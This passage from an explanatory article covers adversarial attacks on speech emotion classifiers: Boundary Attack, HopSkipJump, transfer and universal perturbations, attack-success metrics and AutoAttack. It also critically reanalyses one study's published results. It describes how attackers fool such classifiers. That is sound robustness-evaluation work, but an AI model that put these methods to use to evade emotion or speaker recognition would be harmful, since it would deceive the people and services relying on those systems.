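3. If the label is still wrong, move the input slightly towards the original and query again.
4. If either query returns the original label, discard that move. Then repeat from step 2.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it goes. On a nearly flat boundary, about half of the sideways moves in step 2 should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too large for the curve of the boundary, and the attack shortens them. It has converged when it can no longer move closer to the original without losing the wrong label.

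Boundary Attack starts from an input that the model misclassifies, then uses queries to make the perturbation smaller while keeping the label wrong. An attacker who stops early still gets a wrong label, but the recording may sound like noise. The model's accuracy under the attack is therefore a poor measure of the attack's strength unless the size of the perturbation is also known.

Brendel and colleagues compared Boundary Attack with two white-box attacks on ResNet-50, an image classifier:

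| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Median squared change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 7 | 37 | 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Carlini-Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

Each forward pass that Boundary Attack runs through the model counts as one query. The attack needed 1.2 million queries to reach the smallest perturbation it could find, but far fewer to make the change hard to see.

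Much of this effort is wasted because Boundary Attack learns nothing from the moves it rejects. HopSkipJump, the successor by Chen and colleagues, uses them to estimate the gradient. It first finds a point on the boundary by binary search, repeatedly halving the line between the original and a misclassified input. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of that line's length. The attack then makes B small random changes around this point and calculates

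(1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b,

where u_b is a random direction and δ is the size of the change. The value of φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is the original one. A change that brings back "happiness" thus shows that the opposite direction probably leads away from it.

In the three-feature example, all four directions used earlier raise the score, so the model labels each changed input "happiness" when they are tried at the boundary. Reversing the directions and averaging them gives (−1, 0, 0), a crude estimate about 29 degrees off the best direction, but one that needed only four labels. Chen and colleagues proved that when the directions come from the whole sphere, the expected estimate approaches the true gradient direction as the changes get smaller. HopSkipJump then takes a step in the estimated direction, shortening it if necessary to keep the wrong label, and returns to the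 boundary with another binary search.

*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump did better than Boundary Attack against several defended digit classifiers, given the same number of queries. *ADBA* (2024) introduced a way to compare two directions without locating the decision boundary precisely along either.

Attacks that use only the model's final output don't always need more queries than attacks that use its scores. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack* lists about 10,000 queries for Occam, a speech recognition attack that uses only the final transcript. That is a tenth of the number for SGEA. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023) calls attacks with as many queries as Occam impractical against commercial speaker recognition when the attacker has to play the sound aloud. Just playing 10,000 three-second clips would take more than eight hours.

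### Preparing the attack on another model

A transfer attack can use any of the gradient attacks on the surrogate. It works if the surrogate and the victim respond to the same features of speech. Suppose the surrogate in the three-feature example has weights (1.5, −0.5, −0.2). FGSM on the surrogate would lower the first feature and raise the other two. Raising the third feature raises the victim's score, so the score falls by 2.5ε overall instead of 3.5ε. The attack still works, but it needs a budget of 0.28 instead of 0.2.

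An attacker can train a surrogate on similar recordings instead of downloading a public model. They can also train one on the victim model's outputs, which requires queries during training but none to attack later clips. Computing the perturbation on several surrogates at once makes it less dependent on any one model's peculiarities. Chang and colleagues argue that iterative gradient attacks often transfer poorly because they fit the perturbation too closely to one model and one clip. Strengthening an attack on the surrogate may therefore weaken its effect on the victim model.

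One remedy is to optimize the perturbation for a second objective that does not depend on the surrogate's labels. In speech recognition, *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) uses a separate network to extract acoustic features. While attacking the surrogate, the method also makes the altered clip's features more similar to those of a recording of the target sentence. The equivalent for emotion recognition would be to make a happy clip's acoustic features more like those of a sad one.

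Computing a separate perturbation for each clip takes time. An attacker can avoid this by training a generator, a network that takes a clip and outputs a perturbation for it. During training, the attacker adds each perturbation to its clip, passes the result through the surrogate, and adjusts the generator's weights so that the surrogate makes more mistakes. Once trained, the generator needs only one forward pass per clip. Chang and colleagues' STAA-Net is a generator of this type for emotion recognition. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) describes a generator that works on an audio codec's compressed representation instead of the audio samples, and reports targeted success rates from 77% to 99% on several audio classifiers.

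A universal perturbation takes even less work during the attack, because the same one is added to every clip. The attacker looks for the v that maximises the average of J(x + v, y) over many recordings. In the linear example, v = (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2) lowers every clip's score by 0.7. It flips every happy clip that scores less than 0.7, but it can't flip sad clips, because it pushes them further from the boundary. In a neural network, the same v can shift different clips' scores by different amounts, but a universal perturbation may still work mainly by pushing clips towards one emotion. That would suit a caller who wants to sound neutral. Since the caller can't know exactly when each sentence will start, the perturbation would also have to work at any position in the clip.

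The least demanding approach is to alter every recording in a fixed way, such as adding background noise or changing the pitch, without using any model to choose the change. According to Facchinetti and colleagues, the first black-box attack on emotion recognition added faint noise. In a linear model with 33,408 equally large weights, random noise would typically have to be about 183 times (the square root of 33,408) as large as an FGSM perturbation to shift the score equally far. Real noise can be more effective than this if it changes many features in the same direction or is unlike anything in the model's training data.

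### What it means when a black-box attack wins

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. They have a copy of the model, so they can run Boundary Attack and use the copy to answer every query. They can also try gradient attacks and keep the best result. If both attackers choose from the same set of allowed perturbations and have enough computing time, an ideal white-box attacker never does worse than a black-box attacker.

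Experiments compare particular algorithms, so a black-box attack can still outperform a white-box one, possibly because it made larger changes to the input. Facchinetti and colleagues found that Boundary Attack, a black-box method, reduced accuracy on German speech to 4.5%, compared with 6.7% for BIM, a white-box method. But Boundary Attack changed each spectrogram cell by 0.757 on average, almost five times BIM's 0.159. Because the two attacks weren't limited to the same size of change, the result doesn't show that Boundary Attack was stronger.

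The white-box attack may also have searched poorly. In the ResNet-50 comparison, Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations than Carlini-Wagner, which Brendel and colleagues ran with its default settings. DeepFool, another gradient-based attack, found even smaller ones.

White-box attacks can also fail because the gradients are unusable. Brendel and colleagues tested networks with defensive distillation, which pushes the output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the loss almost vanishes. FGSM failed completely. Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels, still worked, and on handwritten digits its median squared perturbation was only about a sixth larger than on an ordinary network. If a black-box attack outperforms a white-box attack at equal perturbation size, that is therefore a reason to check the white-box attack for vanishing gradients, too few steps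 or poor settings.

A black-box attack may also compare poorly with a white-box one only because it ran out of queries. Facchinetti and colleagues limited Boundary Attack to 100 iterations, each with at most three trials of ten candidates. This allows a few thousand queries per clip, far fewer than the 1.2 million the attack needed to converge on ResNet-50, so at least some of its large perturbations may be due to stopping early.

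## How attack success is measured

Facchinetti and colleagues report how many clips their models still label correctly after an attack, while Chang and colleagues report how often an attack succeeds. The two figures generally don't add up to 100%, because the two groups differ in how they count clips that the model mislabeled before the attack.

### Counting successes

Accuracy under attack is the share of all test clips that the classifier labels correctly after the attack. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 clips correctly before an attack and 60 after it. It had also labeled 10 of those 60 correctly before the attack. It had labeled the other 50 incorrectly, and the attack happened to correct them. The table compares this attack with one that changes nothing.

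| Measure | This attack | An attack that changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack (correct afterwards, out of all clips) | 60/1,000 = 6% | 90% |
| Robust accuracy (correct before and after, out of all clips) | 10/1,000 = 1% | 90% |
| Errors after the attack, out of all clips | 940/1,000 = 94% | 10% |
| Success on initially correct clips | 890/900 = 98.9% | 0% |
| Changed predictions, out of all clips | 94% to 99% | 0% |

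The last row is a range because the other figures don't determine the exact share of predictions that changed. The attack changed the prediction on 890 clips that had been correct and 50 that had been wrong, or 94% of the clips. Another 50 clips were wrong both before and after the attack. If all of them changed from one wrong emotion to another, the share is 99%.

A paper could report any row except the first two as its "attack success rate". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that many papers require the model to have classified the original input correctly, but others accept any change of label. For example, *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) defines an adversarial example by a change in the model's prediction.

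Chang and colleagues define the success rate as the share of adversarial examples that cause a misclassification. Taken literally, this would give an attack with no effect a success rate equal to the model's error rate, which was about 21% for Emo18 on the DEMoS test clips. But an attack that changed a single audio sample scored 0.00% there, so they must have counted either changed predictions or errors on clips the model initially classified correctly. For a model with 79% accuracy, those two rates can differ by up to 21 percentage points.

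The success rate on initially correct clips is a better measure than post-attack accuracy for comparing attacks across models. Suppose an attack leaves accuracy at 40% and corrects no errors. It succeeded on 56% of the initially correct clips if the model started at 90% accuracy, but only 20% if the model started at 50%.

Emotion researchers often report unweighted average recall (UAR) as well as accuracy, because some emotions are much more common than others in their datasets. Recall is the share of one emotion's clips that the model labels correctly, and UAR is the average recall across all emotions. Suppose 700 of 1,000 clips are neutral and 100 each are angry, happy and sad. An attack that makes the model answer "neutral" every time leaves accuracy at 70%, which looks like a modest effect, but UAR falls to 25%, the level of random guessing among four emotions. A strong attack can push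 both figures well below that level, because it steers the model away from the correct label.

### Budget and effort

Each of these rates depends on the budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the budget. Suppose the smallest perturbations that fool a model on five clips have L-infinity sizes of 0.002, 0.004, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.2. The success rate is then 40% with a budget of 0.005, 80% with 0.05 and 100% with 0.2. An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation, such as DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, gives the whole curve in one run, since the experimenter only has to sort the clips by perturbation size. FGSM and PGD need a separate run for each budget, or a binary search for the smallest successful budget on each clip.

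When success rate is plotted against perturbation budget, the curves of two attacks can cross. One attack might fool the model on 60% of clips at a budget of 0.005 and 70% at 0.05, while another fools it on 30% and 95%. Testing only one of these budgets would not reveal that the ranking reverses at the other. In their main comparison, Facchinetti and colleagues show each attack only at the setting that gave the lowest accuracy, choosing the smaller perturbation in a tie, so they compare one point from each curve, at different perturbation sizes.

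If an attack has no limit on perturbation size, its success rate should always be close to 100%, so the rate isn't very informative. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the median or mean perturbation size instead. In the example with five clips, the median is 0.01 but the mean is 0.049, mostly because one clip needed a much larger perturbation.

The experimenter also has to decide how to count failed attacks when measuring perturbation size. Chang and colleagues average over successful examples only, which they consider fairer. But this can make an attack that succeeds only on the easiest clips look gentler than one that also succeeds on the hard ones. Their single-sample attack, computed on wav2vec 2.0, has the best signal-to-noise ratio on the DEMoS test clips, about 37.5 decibels against roughly 17 for the others, but it succeeded on only 0.13% of the clips, which is at most a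 dozen recordings. Counting each failure as an infinitely large perturbation and taking the median avoids this problem.

The effort an attack requires also matters, especially for black-box attacks. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on common image datasets generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Seconds per clip are harder to compare across studies because they depend on the hardware and the network's design. Chang and colleagues' PGD took 1.16 seconds per DEMoS test clip on Emo18 but 0.57 seconds on wav2vec 2.0, which has about 70 times as many parameters. One likely reason is that Emo18's LSTM layers process the time steps one after another.

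STAA-Net is a generator that takes 0.01 seconds per clip, but only after 20 epochs of training. Because that training time can be spread over every clip attacked, the average time per clip is much lower for an attacker with a thousand clips than for an attacker with one.

### Four measures of size

The L0, L2 and L-infinity sizes are the usual choices for setting a budget, but papers on speech often report other measures afterwards. Facchinetti and colleagues use the mean change per value:

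mean change = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|) / n,

averaged over the clips. This favours attacks that change few values. Changing ten cells of a 33,408-cell spectrogram by 5 each gives a mean of 0.0015, while changing every cell by 0.1 gives 0.1, or 67 times as much. By Euclidean length the two perturbations are nearly equal, at 15.8 and 18.3. By the largest single change, the ten-cell perturbation is 50 times *larger*.

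Chang and colleagues report the percentage of values that the attack changes. They call this "sparsity", although a lower percentage means a sparser perturbation. This percentage does not measure how much each value changes.

They also report the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in which a higher number means a quieter perturbation relative to the speech. Their formula compares the two peaks:

peak-based SNR = 20 · log₁₀(max x / max δ).

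The more usual formula in audio engineering compares the energy of the whole clip with that of the whole perturbation:

energy-based SNR = 10 · log₁₀(Σxᵢ² / Σδᵢ²).

The difference can be very large. For example, suppose a three-second clip has 48,000 samples, a peak of 0.5 and a root-mean-square level (the square root of the average squared sample) of 0.05. One attacker adds a hiss that moves every sample up or down by 0.05, while another adds a click that moves a single sample by 0.5.

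| Measure | Hiss | Click |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change per value | 0.05 | 0.00001 |
| Share of values changed | 100% | 0.002% |
| Peak-based SNR | 20 dB | 0 dB |
| Energy-based SNR | 0 dB | 27 dB |

The hiss has a lower peak than the speech but just as much energy. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work for the rule that listeners can't perceive a perturbation at an SNR of about 20 decibels or more. Even if that rule is sound, it isn't safe to apply to the peak-based formula, because this hiss would count as imperceptible.

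For a given clip, an L-infinity budget also largely determines the peak-based SNR, because any perturbation that reaches the limit of 0.05 at even one sample gets the same score. On the DEMoS test clips, with Emo18 as the surrogate, PGD, SparseFool and STAA-Net all scored between 17.4 and 17.5 decibels, even though SparseFool changed 98% of the samples and STAA-Net about 6%. If both had moved every changed sample by the full 0.05, their energy-based SNRs would have differed by 12 decibels.

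The measures in the table don't show whether a person would hear the perturbation, which only listening tests can determine. If every sample moved up by 0.05, instead of up or down at random, all four figures would be the same as for the hiss. But a listener would hear almost nothing, because the ear responds to changes in pressure and a constant shift produces none. Loud speech can also hide a noise that would be obvious in a pause, and a single figure for the whole clip doesn't reflect that.

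### Signs of a faulty evaluation

A low success rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attack didn't work properly. Carlini and colleagues list several checks that help tell the two apart. They wrote the checks for researchers who propose defences, but a comparison of attacks can go wrong in the same ways.

An attack's success rate should never fall as its budget grows, and iterative attacks should beat single-step ones. If an iterative attack doesn't, plotting the loss after each step will often show the fault, such as a step size that is too large. If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the attack had not converged.

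With a large enough perturbation budget, any attack should succeed on nearly every input. Carlini and colleagues point out that an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Similarly, if no audio clip has a peak above 0.5, the same budget lets an attacker reduce every clip to silence. If an emotion classifier still scores 60% under such an attack, the attack is not working properly.

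Black-box attacks shouldn't beat white-box ones, and Carlini and colleagues recommend checking this for each clip as well as on average. If only the black-box attack succeeds on some clips, this suggests that the gradients are misleading, and the experimenter should look at what those clips have in common.

Random noise is an even simpler baseline. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, tested an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits and found that PGD reduced its accuracy from 99.2% to zero, while random noise reduced it only to 85.3%. One would expect a gap that wide from a working attack. They also trained a network on PGD examples, and its accuracy was 93.7% under PGD and 93.8% under random noise. The network may be that robust, but when a gradient attack does no better than noise, it is worth trying a different attack before drawing that conclusion.

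These checks are hard to apply well. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, cite 13 defences whose developers overestimated their robustness even though Carlini and colleagues had already published their advice. They therefore proposed automatic tests for six ways in which a gradient attack can fail:

- The gradient is zero, or the program can't compute it.
- The loss is erratic around the input. The test makes 100 tiny random changes and raises a flag if the loss moves by 10% or more on average.
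- The attack finds an adversarial example but then moves on and returns a later point that doesn't fool the model.
- The attack stops too early. The flag goes up if the last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss.
- The example fools the surrogate but not the victim.
- The attack gets stuck and fails even with no budget at all to respect.

The third of these was a software fault that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used libraries. The libraries include the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which Facchinetti and colleagues used, and Torchattacks, on which Chang and colleagues based their PGD. Depending on the version they ran, either group may have discarded some successful attacks, which would make the gradient attacks look weaker than they are.

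### Running several attacks on each clip

In worst-case reporting, a clip counts as robust only if every attack fails on it, because an attacker who fails with one method can try another. Suppose attack A fools a model on clips 1 to 6 out of ten, and attack B fools it on clips 4 to 9. The model's accuracy is 40% under either attack alone, but its worst-case accuracy is 10%, because clip 10 is the only one on which both attacks fail.

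*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test built on this principle. Its four attacks have fixed settings, so they need no tuning for each model. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and, whenever progress stalls, halve the step size and return to the best point so far. FAB is a gradient attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses the model's scores to guide a random search, with 5,000 queries.

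The two versions of PGD differ in the loss they maximise. One uses the ordinary training loss, so its gradient can vanish as it does on networks with defensive distillation. Multiplying all of a model's raw scores by 1,000 can be enough to cause this, although it doesn't change any label. The other version uses a ratio that such scaling can't affect:

loss = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the correct label, z_other the highest score among the other labels, and z₁ and z₃ the highest and third-highest scores overall. If happiness is correct and the scores are 5 for happiness, 3 for sadness and 1 for neutral, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying every score by 1,000 gives the same result.

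Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 image classifiers trained to resist attacks. In all but one case, accuracy was lower than the classifier's developers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. Measured accuracy can therefore depend heavily on the choice of attack. One model classified 79.28% of the images correctly without an attack, and its developers had reported 52.4% under attack.

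| Attack on this model | Access | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FAB | White-box | 79.28% |
| PGD version with the training loss | White-box | 39.99% |
| PGD version with the ratio loss | White-box | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | Black-box | 20.44% |
| All four together | Both | 18.50% |

The model would have seemed completely robust if tested only with FAB. Square Attack was the strongest single attack on this model, and it ranked first or tied for first on all nine handwritten-digit models in the main comparison. So black-box attacks sometimes beat white-box ones at an equal budget.

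In the same experiment, an attack's reliability can be measured by its largest gap behind the best attack on any one model. PGD with the ratio loss was never more than 12 points behind, while the largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for PGD with the training loss. An attack with a good average can therefore still fail almost completely on a particular model.

AutoAttack is a minimum standard, and stronger attacks may exist. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy known under any attack. AutoAttack would also need some adjustment for emotion classifiers, because two of its attacks target nine wrong labels in turn and a classifier with five emotions has only four. Pintor and colleagues identified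 a further problem in transfer experiments. When AutoAttack fails on the surrogate, it returns the original input, so the experimenter would be testing the victim on an unaltered clip.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

To compare white-box and black-box attacks on emotion classifiers, experimenters should run both on the same trained models and the same clips, using only clips the models classified correctly before the attack. Both attacks should alter the same input, either the waveform or the spectrogram, and have the same goal, either any wrong label or a chosen one. Small differences between attacks on a small dataset may be due to chance. An accuracy of 6% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 clips and about 3.3 points with 200.

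Effort is harder to equalise. A test of how vulnerable the model is should run each attack until more steps or queries no longer help. A test of what an outsider could do to an online service should give the black-box attack a realistic query limit and report it. The experimenter also has to tune each attack a similar amount, because reporting only the best result favours an attack tried with ten settings over one tried with two.

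Perturbation size is the most difficult condition because the attacks minimise different measures of it. The cleanest solution is to compare attacks that share a measure. PGD and Square Attack can both work within an L-infinity budget. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner can be compared with Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump by Euclidean length, and JSMA with PixelAttack by the number of cells changed.

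## Seven attacks compared on one emotion classifier in three languages

Facchinetti and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on German, Italian and English speech and ran five white-box and two black-box attacks on each version. JSMA, a white-box attack that changes a small number of spectrogram cells, reduced accuracy the most in all three languages, to between 1% and 2%. Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label, lowered accuracy more than most of the white-box attacks did on German but less than any of them did on English. The researchers concluded that JSMA was the strongest attack and that black-box attacks don't necessarily do worse than white-box ones.

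The supplementary figures make the order of the strongest attacks doubtful, because the differences between these attacks may mostly reflect how often each one happened to correct the classifier's mistakes.

### The recordings and the classifiers

The researchers kept five emotions per dataset. They dropped some that overlapped heavily with others in a preliminary analysis and some that were much more or less common than the rest. To get more data, they made eight altered copies of every recording, four with the speed changed and four with the pitch changed. They then set aside 20% of the resulting three-second clips for testing.

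| Dataset | Emotions kept | Recordings | Clips after copying and cutting | Test clips | Accuracy before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoDB (German) | Boredom, neutral, happiness, sadness, disgust | 339 | 4,181 | 837 | 90.9% |
| EMOVO (Italian) | Neutral, happiness, fear, disgust, surprise | 420 | 4,931 | 987 | 87.2% |
| RAVDESS (English) | Happiness, fear, sadness, disgust, surprise | 960 | 8,952 | 1,791 | 91.1% |

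The classifier cuts each spectrogram into nine slices of a third of a second. Its convolutional layers process each slice separately, and an LSTM layer then reads the nine results forwards and backwards. Facchinetti and colleagues compared seven versions of this design, and the second smallest did best. They then enlarged its LSTM layer from 3 units to 256 and tuned the training settings for each language.

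They standardised the spectrograms before training, so the perturbation sizes below are in standard deviations.

### The settings for each attack

All seven attacks were untargeted. The researchers tried several settings for most of them, and the last column shows the setting that resulted in the lowest accuracy.

| Attack | Access | Settings tried | Setting reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | White-box | ε of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 | 1.25 German, 0.5 Italian, 0.25 English |
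| BIM | White-box | The same five values of ε, with up to 100 steps of 0.1 | 0.25 |
| DeepFool | White-box | Up to 1, 5 or 20 steps | 5 |
| JSMA | White-box | Changes of −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1 per step, in any cell | 1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | White-box | L2 and L-infinity versions, at most 10 iterations | L-infinity |
| PixelAttack | Black-box | 1, 5 or 10 cells, at most 20 generations | 10 |
| Boundary Attack | Black-box | One setting, at most 100 iterations | The only one |

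The comparison leaves out the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner because of a suspected software bug. Boundary Attack had only one setting, while FGSM and BIM each had five, which gave them more chances to produce a good result.

### The published results

This is the accuracy that each attack left at its reported setting:

| Attack | German | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.9% | 87.2% | 91.1% |
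| JSMA | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepFool | 6.1% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| BIM | 6.7% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 6.9% | 8.5% | 6.0% |
| FGSM | 10.9% | 7.0% | 14.6% |
| Boundary Attack | 4.5% | 7.6% | 20.4% |
| PixelAttack | 54.7% | 36.4% | 32.2% |

Random guessing among five emotions would score about 20%, so most of these attacks pushed accuracy well below chance. JSMA ranks first and PixelAttack last in all three languages, but the order of the other five changes with the language. On Italian speech, five attacks left accuracy between 7.0% and 8.6%, a difference of about 16 clips out of 987.

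The attacks differ far more in the size of their changes and how long they take. The times are for the whole test set on a workstation with one graphics card.

| Attack | Mean change, German | Italian | English | Seconds, German | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 226 | 136 | 374 |
| DeepFool | 1.894 | 1.105 | 1.327 | 8 | 8 | 23 |
| BIM | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.147 | 25 | 29 | 52 |
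| Carlini-Wagner | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.027 | 4,231 | 5,159 | 9,883 |
| FGSM | 1.070 | 0.436 | 0.198 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.757 | 1.023 | 1.314 | 623 | 911 | 2,133 |
| PixelAttack | 0.0006 | 0.0008 | 0.0009 | 1,437 | 1,395 | 1,928 |

Carlini-Wagner, a white-box attack, was the slowest in every language, at about five seconds per clip. The two black-box attacks took between 0.7 and 1.7 seconds per clip, longer than the other white-box attacks. Facchinetti and colleagues attribute this to the black-box attacker's limited information about the model.

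Language made little difference to the white-box attacks. The researchers calculated that the classifier's average accuracy under these attacks was 6.3% on German, 6.8% on Italian and 6.7% on English. After ranking the three languages separately for each attack, they suggested that English was the most vulnerable and Italian the most resistant. However, each language had only one dataset, with different actors and emotions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the language from that of the recordings.

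Accuracy also differed little between men and women, except under PixelAttack, which left 41.9% accuracy on English-speaking women and 22.5% on English-speaking men. White-box attacks left lower accuracy on men in 9 of 15 comparisons, which is close to an even split. That count may be wrong, because the published German figures for men and women were probably swapped for both Boundary Attack and Carlini-Wagner. Boundary Attack's figures are 5.7% for women and 3.8% for men, which would average 5.0% over the 522 clips of women and 315 of men. Swapping them gives 4.5%, the published total. Swapping Carlini-Wagner's figures also gives its published total.

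### Results that a working attack should not produce

In each language, BIM left the classifier with the same accuracy at all five budgets. On German speech, accuracy was 6.7% whether each cell could move by 0.25 or by 1.25. The average loss on German rose from 23 to 33, so the larger perturbations made the classifier more certain of its wrong answers without lowering its accuracy. Facchinetti and colleagues thought that 100 steps might be too many for this problem and recommended investigating further.

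With a budget that large, an attack that takes 100 steps should fool the classifier on nearly every clip. But the classifier still labeled about 56 German clips correctly at every budget, so something other than too small a budget must have kept the accuracy from falling.

FGSM became less effective on English as its budget grew. The classifier's accuracy rose from 14.6% at ε = 0.25 to 18.8%, 20.4% and 20.7% at the next three budgets, then dipped to 19.8%. This is less suspicious, because FGSM always takes the full step and can overshoot. The five English emotions are equally common, so a classifier that gave every clip the same label would score about 20%. Large perturbations may have drowned out the speech. A test with random noise of the same size would have helped show this, but the researchers didn't run one.

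The strangest result is that DeepFool, which is designed to find the shortest perturbation that changes the label, made the largest mean change of all seven attacks in every language. The Euclidean length of a perturbation is at least its mean change times 183, the square root of the number of cells. DeepFool's perturbations on German were therefore at least 346 long on average. BIM changed no cell by more than 0.25, so its perturbations were at most 46 long, less than a seventh of DeepFool's average, yet it left almost the same accuracy.

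### Attacks that may have corrected mistakes

An untargeted attack moves the classifier's output away from a chosen label, which can be the correct label or the one the classifier predicts. The choice matters only for clips that the classifier already gets wrong. Moving away from the correct label will leave those clips wrong, while moving away from the predicted label may correct some of them.

The paper doesn't state which label the attacks used. The code repository, *thesis adversarial ml audio*, includes a notebook for running the attacks, but its description doesn't mention the label either. The software may have used the predicted label by default, in which case even a perfect attack would not have brought accuracy to zero. Several features of the results fit this hypothesis.

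Under four of the seven attacks, the classifier always labelled fewer clips correctly than it had mislabelled before the attack. The counts below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Dataset | Wrong before attack | Correct after BIM | After DeepFool | After Carlini-Wagner | After JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoDB (German) | 76 | 56 | 51 | 58 | 11 |
| EMOVO (Italian) | 126 | 75 | 85 | 84 | 22 |
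| RAVDESS (English) | 159 | 106 | 93 | 107 | 30 |

Every clip that the classifier got right after an attack could therefore be one it originally got wrong. In that case, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner would have corrected between 58% and 76% of the original mistakes. That is plausible, because when a classifier is wrong, the correct emotion is often its second choice and so the easiest one to reach. The paper's conclusion gives the Italian classifier's original accuracy as 89.5% instead of 87.2%, but even then it would have made about 103 mistakes, which is more than the number of clips it got right after any of these attacks.

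The hypothesis would also explain a result that alarmed the researchers. The Italian classifier was the least accurate before the attacks but seemed the most resistant to four of the seven, including BIM, DeepFool and JSMA. The English classifier was the most accurate but seemed the least resistant to four. If the attacks were correcting mistakes, a less accurate classifier would look more robust because it makes more mistakes that the attacks could correct.

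The figures for men and women follow the same pattern. The Italian classifier initially mislabelled 14.8% of women's clips and 10.7% of men's. After BIM, it correctly labelled 8.8% and 6.4%, so its accuracy after the attack was about 60% of its original error rate for both groups. On German speech, the classifier was originally more accurate for women than for men, but it was less accurate for women after a BIM, DeepFool or JSMA attack.

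BIM's constant accuracy also fits this explanation. Once the classifier has switched to another emotion, the easiest way to raise the loss further is to make that new emotion more probable. If the classifier first mistook a sad clip for a happy one and BIM moved it to "sadness" in the first few steps, the clip would stay correctly classified however large the budget. The average loss would still rise because most other clips would be moving further from their correct labels.

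Vanishing gradients could also make BIM insensitive to its budget. If the classifier were so certain about some clips that the gradient was exactly zero, BIM would leave those clips unchanged at every budget. But Boundary Attack uses no gradients, and it also left fewer clips correct on German and Italian than the classifier had originally misclassified. Vanishing gradients also wouldn't obviously explain why the remaining accuracy follows the original error rate so closely. They may still have played some part, since one would expect them in a classifier that is very certain of its answers.

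JSMA needs a slightly different explanation because its original form aims at a chosen label. If the software picked a random target from the four emotions that the classifier hadn't predicted, the target would be the correct emotion for a quarter of the clips it originally got wrong. The attack would then leave about 19 German, 32 Italian and 40 English clips correctly classified. The actual counts of 11, 22 and 30 are lower, so the match is only rough. But a random target would still correct far fewer mistakes than the second-choice emotion would, which could explain JSMA's apparent lead.

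On this account, JSMA, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner could all have succeeded on every clip that the classifier originally got right. JSMA would rank first only because it corrected fewer of the classifier's mistakes. The same effect could explain Boundary Attack's lead over BIM on German, where the classifier got 38 clips right under Boundary Attack and 56 under BIM.

For DeepFool, part of the hypothesis needs no assumption about the software, because the attack's original form stops as soon as the prediction changes, whether the new prediction is right or wrong. For the other attacks, rerunning them and counting how many of BIM's 56 remaining German clips the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack could settle the matter. If there were none, BIM succeeded completely, but if all 56 were correct, its gradients or settings need another look.

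The L2 version of Carlini-Wagner, which isn't in the main comparison, left 18.8% of German clips and 12.4% of English ones correctly classified. These shares are larger than the classifier's error rates before the attack, so at least 81 German and 63 English clips were classified correctly both before and after it. An attack with no limit on the size of its changes shouldn't fail that often. It probably stopped too early, since it could take only 10 steps for each value of the constant c, compared with the 10,000 that Carlini and Wagner used.

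### Why DeepFool may have overshot

DeepFool sets its step size by dividing the gap between two classifier outputs by the length of that gap's gradient. The outputs should normally be the raw scores. The classifiers here end in a softmax layer, which converts the scores to probabilities, and using those probabilities would make the steps far too long when the classifier is confident.

For example, suppose a classifier with only two labels gives a clip a 99.9% probability of happiness and 0.1% of sadness. The raw scores differ by about 6.9. If the gradient of this difference has length 1, the boundary is about 6.9 away. The probabilities differ by 0.998, but near certainty they barely change with the input, so the gradient of their difference has length of about 0.002. Dividing 0.998 by 0.002 gives a step of about 500, which is about 72 times the correct distance.

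The published figures fit this pattern. On German, DeepFool's mean change was 1.895 with a single step and 1.894 with up to five, so almost all of the perturbation came from the first step. Accuracy still fell from 11.8% to 6.1% with the additional steps. The researchers don't say whether DeepFool received probabilities or raw scores, so this explanation also remains unconfirmed. Either way, these figures are a poor guide to how small DeepFool's perturbations can be on speech.

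### What the perturbation sizes show

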